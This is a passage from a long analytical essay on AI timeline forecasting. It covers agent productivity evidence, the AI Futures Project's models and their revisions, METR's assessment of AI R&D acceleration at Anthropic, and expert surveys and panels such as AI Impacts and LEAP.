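This assumes that the check catches every failure. TechRadar reports that agents' work at OpenAI can look complete but contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Such mistakes make the check take longer, and any it misses take more work to fix later. Running many agents at once also adds to the checking. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, according to Infobae. If each hour of that work needed six minutes of review (an invented figure), reviewing would take more than four and a half hours a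 day.

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually made the work take 19% longer.

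The interval for that slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the AI tools were those of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with AI now. METR's later experiment, listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), suggests that the tools have improved. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both intervals included no effect. By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than measured and that the study needed a different design.

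OpenAI's staff seem to share that reluctance, which is itself a kind of evidence. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer's help and a model from 2024. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. These are hypothetical choices by people who build the product, and the 2025 trial shows how far such impressions can be from measured times. At Anthropic, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while the company's test scores were rising about twice as fast as before. Both could be true if the work that AI speeds up most isn't what limits the company's research.

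### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that a model that could do a job well might still not be used for it for years. They say AI products can spread through the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and that these products spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Their main historical example is electricity, which took decades to raise productivity in factories. This was partly because many owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building, and they gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of production. That required new buildings and new ways of training and organising workers.

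Offices can use AI on the computers they already have, so it doesn't have to wait for new buildings, but they still have to reorganise work. A law firm that lets an agent draft contracts has to decide who checks them, who is liable for errors and how junior lawyers will learn the trade. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that a record time horizon wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. The stable workplace use that Frank Flight cited against Citrini's memo is consistent with that argument.

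Adoption inside AI laboratories has looked quite different. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August, at the prices the company charges customers, and $2,400 a day in October. Agents ran for 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May. OpenAI says that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and that one team stopped holding them. AI laboratories build the tools themselves, employ people who are keen to use them, and don't have to persuade a regulator or a client first.

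Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a forecast that office employment will collapse by 2028, but much weaker against a forecast that a leading AI company will automate most of its own coding by then. It could still affect the second forecast indirectly, if slow sales left AI companies without the money for more computing power.

Laboratories also have bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power limits how many experiments they can run. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Infobae reports that the post-training and safety researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with every core idea behind its two latest models, but that some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer one in conversation with Codex, the company's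 coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Until they lose it, the share of the work that people do limits how fast research can go. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half no faster than before, research would go only twice as fast.

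## How much of a model's date comes from evidence and how much from assumptions?

A straight line through past results gives dates that are too late if AI speeds up AI research, and too early if companies run short of chips, electricity or money. To allow for both possibilities, forecasters build models in which the pace of progress depends on factors like these. They need a number for each factor, but nobody has measured some of the most important ones.

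### From the brain to automated research

Early models used the human brain as a benchmark. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of how many operations the brain performs each second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She counted better algorithms as the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. Forecasters call the combined quantity *effective compute*. If a company trains a model with three times as much computing power as the last one, and better software doubles what it gets from each unit, effective compute rises sixfold. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

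Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop between AI and research. He divided the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over tasks, more research gets done, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks. He also assumed that each improvement takes more research than the last, which slows the loop. With his original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With updated figures for both, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so about a decade of his forecast depended on a few inputs that later data could correct.

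### An assumed curve

The AI Futures Project's own first model came out with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It predicted when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. One version extrapolated the trend in METR's 80% time horizons. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Within months, a computational physicist went through the code and published a long critique, much of it about the second curve.

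Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before and r is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, T ÷ (1 − r), where T is the length of the first doubling. With r at 0.9, that is ten times T. The model's central estimate for T was 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, around January 2029, whatever its starting value.

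Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. This is how long AI would take to get there from three starting points, of which only the first is real:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26 | 117 months | 42 months |
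| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the exponential forecast by more than 13 years, but the accelerating one by only eight months. The test is artificial, since nobody thinks AI's horizon is 15 nanoseconds, and the initial doubling time of 4.5 months came loosely from METR's data. But the date also depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which wasn't based on any measurement. At 5%, AI would need 51 months to get from 15 minutes to ten years, and at 15% it would need 28. The original model drew many of its inputs from ranges but treated the 10% as certain.

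Past data couldn't determine the shape of the curve. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, which then covered 11 models, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The idea that AGI would have an infinite horizon is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when or how sharply.

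Other parts of the model also had little connection with data. When run backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI research about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of its forecasters estimated the gain at 3–30%. A second version was supposed to start from a curve fitted to a research benchmark, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered by hand, though Lifland said the fitted curve had informed those dates.

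Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before publication, and he accepted several of its points. He agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve, acknowledged that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model, and replaced the fixed 10% with a range in a new version. He still disagreed about method. He had never fully trusted the model's date for a superhuman coder, which was December 2028 when his own median was 2030.

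### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released a replacement in December 2025. In simplified form, it repeats these steps as time passes:

1. The forecaster projects how much computing power and how many staff the leading AI company will have.
2. People and AI systems write the code for experiments, and the company runs as many as its computing power allows.
3. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gains from each experiment.
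4. The gains make the software more efficient, but each one takes more research than the last.
5. Software efficiency and training compute together give effective compute.
6. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and gives it better research taste, which changes steps 2 and 3.

To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecaster extrapolates METR's time horizons as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time, then guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The trend and the guess together determine how much effective compute is required, and the simulation gives the date when the company reaches that amount.

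After that, better coding helps less and less, because computing power limits how many experiments the company can run. Further acceleration has to come mostly from research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. Superintelligence arrives when, at virtually every mental task, AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

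How fast AI gets from one to the other depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the model's median case it doesn't, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the previous one. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months (an invented figure), the formula above would give 13 years for ten doublings in the new model's median case and 19 months in the old model. Growth in computing power would shorten the 13 years, but the gap shows how much the forecast depends on one ratio. The team had no direct measurements of AI's research taste over time, so it estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

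The forecaster gives a range for each uncertain parameter, and the simulation runs many times with values drawn from those ranges. In 38% of runs with Lifland's ranges, taste alone was enough to make the doublings get faster. Such percentages reflect only what the forecaster considered possible, so they don't account for mistakes in the model. Lifland therefore moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors and possible data shortages. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085.

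### Which numbers move the date

The AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of the parameters and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo's settings put the Automated Coder in about 2029. When he replaced the accelerating time horizon curve with an exponential one and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, the date became 2030.

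The team's explanation of its own revision is even more informative. With Lifland's median settings, the April 2025 model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the December model gave December 2031. He traced the five years roughly as follows:

| Reason for the later date | Years added |
|---|---|
| Early AI speeds up research less | 2 |
| Experiments need scarce computing power | 1 |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 |
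| Other updated parameters | 1 |

The first row includes two clear mistakes in the old model, a bug and a failure to account for software gains becoming harder to find. In the last row, about 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings predicted. Only those 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total, clearly came from comparing the old forecast with results, though the slower growth in computing power may also reflect new information. The team acknowledges that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

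By August 2026 the team preferred a different input, *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* sets out a simple version in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. To go from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which ends in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives:

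| Changed setting | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Uplift now 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2, the top of METR's experimental results | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The date moves by more than a year and a half depending on the present value of uplift, which can in principle be measured today. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May said AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw some reason to doubt even the lower estimate. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Output records also need interpretation. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day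 in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

In August, the forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The team took this agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust, but changed them substantially within three months.

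### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's access included the scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and software efficiency, staff surveys and spending on agents, according to its own list, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving its own successors). METR also interviewed about 15 staff.

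METR's best-known result is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. For forecasting what comes next, the cause of this acceleration matters more than its size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain.

Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that revealing the causes would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". That is a plausible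 reason. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still disagree with the 80%.

According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index behind the 1.9 acceleration estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than in that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

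The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public Epoch index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by about the same factor, the same cause could explain both, with Anthropic benefiting a year later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

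METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly about what has sustained the pace since. This matters a great deal for the forecast because a change of training method could double the speed of progress once, after which it would stay at the new speed, but if AI's help is responsible, better AI should speed up progress again.

A jump could also make the trend look steeper than it is. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's first model in a new and larger class. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well, but a jump alone did not, because of the strong unreleased models that came after it. Mowshowitz likewise says that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single step and the underlying pace never changed.

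### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted parts.

Her calculation has three steps. First, part of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute, which hasn't sped up, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall growth rate. Second, software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen 4 to 9 times. Third, new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after some months at the new pace, labour may need to have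 risen about 10 times.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but the agreement is weak support. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the second step. If labour accounts for 70% of research output instead of half, software that improves two to three times as fast requires only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. If labour accounts for 30%, it requires 10 to 39 times as much. She says the figure could plausibly be substantially higher or lower than 10.

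The result is also hard to reconcile with the August forecasts, when Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at a factor of 2. Coding is only part of research labour and probably the part that AI speeds up most, so a tenfold gain in labour implies at least a tenfold gain in coding. Uplift is unlikely to have grown fivefold in three months, so either the August estimate was far too low or Cotra's interpretation of METR's findings is wrong.

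### The revision of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives the same number, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The figure put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It also conflicted with the team's own model, which had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

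All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They supported the new date with several quick calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
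| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| A simple feedback model by Davidson | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together but not independent. Most of the methods use data about one company, and several depend on the view that AI caused the recent acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, several of the methods will fail together. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if software progress can keep accelerating without more computing power, which is one of the main points in dispute.

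Filtering the simulations is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability could equally mean that the structure is wrong, and the modellers are considering that possibility too. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 passes the filter. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people and doing little research entirely on its own. When Lifland and colleagues added the condition that AI's contribution in May had been a factor of only 1.2, the remaining runs gave later dates.

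If the acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and the share were still 80%, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, which would have been much less unlikely under the old model. Someone who thought a 1.7-fold contribution had a 4% chance, and now thinks it has a 70% chance (an invented figure), must believe that METR's findings were 56 times as likely if the contribution was real as if it wasn't. Findings can be that persuasive, but that's a lot to expect from a report whose best evidence is hidden. The authors may never have trusted the 4% much, in which case a smaller change of mind would be enough. They wrote quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

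### Responsive forecasts or a loose model

The team's medians have moved later and then earlier, and its headline milestone has changed along the way:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030; AGI: 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder: about 2029; AGI: December 2030 | Automated Coder: mid-2032; AGI: January 2035 |
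| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027; Superhuman AI Researcher: about the end of 2028 | Automated Coder: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 |

Lifland's last change is the largest. In August, his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, he expected a harder milestone to be reached more than two years before that date.

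Forecasters should change their dates when important evidence arrives, so revisions alone don't discredit them. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had listed results that would make his dates earlier, including faster growth in benchmark scores, coding uplift and revenue, so it would be unfair to accuse him of inventing reasons afterwards. The dates also haven't simply moved back by a year each year, as they would if the team were protecting a prediction from failure.

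The large revision in December 2025, which moved the date later, came mostly from rebuilding the model, while the one in November 2026, which moved it earlier, came mostly from outside evidence that was very unlikely under the rebuilt model. Neither revision gives much reason to think that the model narrows down the date. But unlike many informal forecasts, the model produced a prediction definite enough to be proved wrong, and anyone could see how far off it was.

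The two men's ranges from August also differ in how easily they can be tested. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, so events could show within four years that it was wrong. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which may honestly reflect what he knew but is compatible with almost any future. Both men's dates have moved by two years or more between updates, so any single date from the model could move at least that much again.

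Mowshowitz found the METR report grim but unsurprising, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same for some time. He was more surprised that others had not expected it. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz argued that people who had to change their minds a lot had made a mistake earlier. That is partly fair, but company insiders have also made confident claims that proved wrong, and outsiders had reason to wait for an independent check. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. McCandlish, who had seen the evidence, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said, in the same statement carried by KSL, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

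### If nobody slows down

The AI Futures dates assume that nobody slows AI development. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* described its forecasts as conditional on going "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November dates assume no "substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition separates what is technically possible from what governments and companies will choose to do, but people who quote the dates usually leave it out.

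Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 5% with one, and thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown. The overall probability is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 5%, or 38%. If a slowdown happens, nobody can give the 60% a Brier score, because its condition wasn't met. The 38% and the 40% can be scored whether or not a slowdown happens, so a forecaster who wants to be held to account should publish all four numbers. The forecast also needs criteria for deciding whether a slowdown has happened. A two-month delay for safety tests at one company might or might not count as a "substantial" slowdown, and a forecaster whose date is slipping will be tempted to say that it does.

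Even with clear criteria, the results could be misleading, because people are most likely to slow AI down when it's advancing fast. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher is technically feasible by 2027 in 60 out of 100 possible futures. Governments prevent it in 30 of those 60 and don't intervene in the other 40 futures. Among the 70 futures without a slowdown, it arrives in 30, or 43%. A forecaster who correctly put its feasibility at 60% would look overconfident, because the slowdowns removed only futures in which it was feasible.

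The forecast may help to cause the slowdown. Lifland and colleagues use their new dates to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments listened and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would have helped to prevent that outcome, and critics could cite it as another failed prediction. But the forecasters could also use a pause to excuse a date that would have been wrong anyway. One way to distinguish these cases is to check what happened before the pause, such as whether AI's contribution to the speed of research was still growing.

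Forecasts can also push in the other direction. A company that reads that its competitor has doubled its pace may copy its methods or spend more to catch up, which is the risk McCandlish gave as a reason for the redactions. Anthropic has written forecasts into its rules. Cotra reports that its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or merely expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, but in its filing for a stock market listing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already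 crossed an early warning threshold. A company under such rules has to act on an estimate of its own speed while the evidence is still disputed, and its response will affect whether the next year's estimate comes true.

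## What do surveys, expert panels and prediction markets add?

The AI Futures dates come from a few people who work closely together and share many assumptions. Forecasters also have several ways to ask hundreds of people, which should cancel out some of a small group's mistakes.

A one-off survey collects answers from a large sample, so that a few outspoken people aren't taken to represent a whole field. A repeated panel questions the same people each time, which shows whether opinions have changed or only the mix of respondents. In structured deliberation, participants read one another's reasons and revise their answers, which should correct mistakes caused by missing a fact or an argument. Markets and scoring sites reward accuracy, so people have less reason to say whatever sounds bold or respectable.

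All of them rely on combining many answers, and the benefit depends on how far people's errors are related:

typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

Here σ is one forecaster's typical error, N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each person's date for a milestone is typically off by ten years. If the errors are unrelated, the average of 1,000 dates is typically off by about four months. If the correlation is 0.3, perhaps because everyone reads the same papers, the average is off by about five and a half years. With the same correlation, the average of just ten dates is off by about six years, so the other 990 forecasters improve it very little.

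### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% for two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that they can do the same for every occupation.

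| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the first three surveys are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and those for the fourth are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report by Portfolio. Both questions are about when automation will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

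The main risk in a survey like this is that people with unusual views are more likely to answer. Grace writes in *FAQ* that her team tried to prevent this in 2023 by writing to about 20,000 researchers, paying those who took part, and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% responded. The median chance given for human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both in the whole sample and among researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI, so worried people don't seem to have produced that result.

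Some biases remain. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. In 2024 the response rate fell to 10%. Portfolio reports that the sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also old by the time AI Impacts published them in September 2026. They date from December 2024, and at the recent pace measured by METR, the time horizon would have doubled about five times in between.

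### When the wording moves the date

Respondents who were asked about HLMI answered one of two versions of the question. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, the first version put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends partly on the researchers' decision to split the sample evenly.

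The gap between HLMI and full automation is even larger, at 69 years in the 2023 survey. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for full automation, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

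If thinking about particular jobs causes the gap, the later date may be more carefully considered, because the people who gave it had just pictured the hardest cases. But picturing a surgeon may also make people think about licences and patients' trust, which they were instructed to ignore. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any one respondent was inconsistent.

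The combined median is the year when the researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, not the year by which half of them expect it. To find it, the team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the combined median would be 2047, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't have arrived by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

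Many respondents probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the 2047 date is poor evidence of when HLMI will come. Changes between surveys are better evidence because the wording stayed almost the same. The dates for HLMI and full automation both moved earlier after 2022.

Even those changes are hard to interpret. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. But the survey also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and their dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers changed their minds much more about HLMI than about the individual tasks it includes, so some of the shift may have been a change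 of mood.

An older poll is another reason for caution. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an even chance of HLMI around 2040–2050, based on answers collected in 2012 and 2013. The 2024 estimate of 2042 is therefore no earlier than some experts' estimates a decade before. But the older poll used the easier definition of HLMI, which requires only that machines do most professions as well as a typical person.

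Some researchers say that AGI, loosely defined, already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed and another 43.7% expected one within five years. The sample is small, and even a larger one wouldn't have settled what counts as "a wide range" of tasks.

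### The same people, asked again

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which uses monthly surveys to track what experts and the general public believe about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The panel also includes *superforecasters*, generalists picked for being among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

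The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

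The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying their figures by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because it treats separate median answers as if they came from one person. Still, anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' even-odds date for AGI is leaving out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

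LEAP often asks its members to predict what the panel will say in the future, because someone has to judge whether a broad outcome has happened. This has already led to one forecast being misreported. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of the panel's "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, which was how the institute's own report had first put it. According to the correction described in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. An expected share of 23% doesn't determine the chance that a majority will say so. That chance would be zero if everyone were certain the share would be exactly 23%, but it could be as high as 46% if they were uncertain about the share.

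The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Wladawsky-Berger notes that heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level AI by 2026–2029, much earlier than the median expert.

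LEAP's repeated questions show the value of a panel most clearly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these small increases reflect real changes of mind. Three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

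Some of LEAP's forecasts are about METR's time horizons, so they can be checked quickly. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and within half an hour of the other two.

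The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every 216 days, slower even than the 196 days of METR's full record since 2019. Their longer forecast was slower still. They gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, whereas the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours, even the 196-day trend would reach eight hours in August 2027. If the estimate of 7 to 10 hours for GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is right, the model may have reached the experts' 2030 milestone in September 2026.

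### What argument changes

LEAP's members mostly answer separately. In the *Delphi method*, experts give ratings anonymously, see how others reasoned, and then revise their ratings. This lets them learn from one another without letting the most senior person decide the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a recent example.

In that study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists disinformation, cyberattacks and the concentration of power among the 24.

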